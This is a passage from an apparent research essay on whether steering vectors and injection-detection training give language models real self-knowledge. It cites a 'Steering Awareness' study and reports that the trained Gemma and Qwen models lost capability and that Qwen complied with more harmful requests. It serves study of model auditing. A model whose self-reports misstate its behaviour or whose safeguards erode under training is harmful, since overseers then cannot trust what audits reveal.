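That mode could also be a change of character. A vector that makes the model speak as someone with something to confess would produce false confessions when the model has nothing to admit. It would also produce true ones, because the model's habits influence what it says. If so, steering towards a suitable role should increase both kinds. To show that the vector improves self-knowledge, experimenters would need to find that it increases claims of each behaviour more in models that have the behaviour than in models that don't.

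*Steering Awareness* comes closest to separating what training adds from what was already there. In the trained Gemma, the effects of different injected concepts gradually turn towards a shared direction in the later layers, and this direction leads the model to report an injection. The untrained model transforms injected vectors in a similarly regular way, but the result doesn't trigger the trained model's report. *Steering Awareness* concludes that training redirected an existing process towards a new output. The untrained model carries information about the injection forward, but there is no sign that it uses this information to answer the question.

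The training can also change the model the auditor wanted to learn about. Gemma's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on a general knowledge test and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school maths problems. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%. A self-report from the trained model may therefore be correct about that model but wrong about the original.

Only tests on the untrained model can show whether it uses the information without being trained to. Llama 3 8B detected 8.1% of injections before training. An experimenter could first check that this rate exceeds the model's false-alarm rate, then find the process that carries the signal in the trained copy and block the same process in the original. If the original stopped detecting injections but its other answers stayed the same, this would show that it was already using that process before training.
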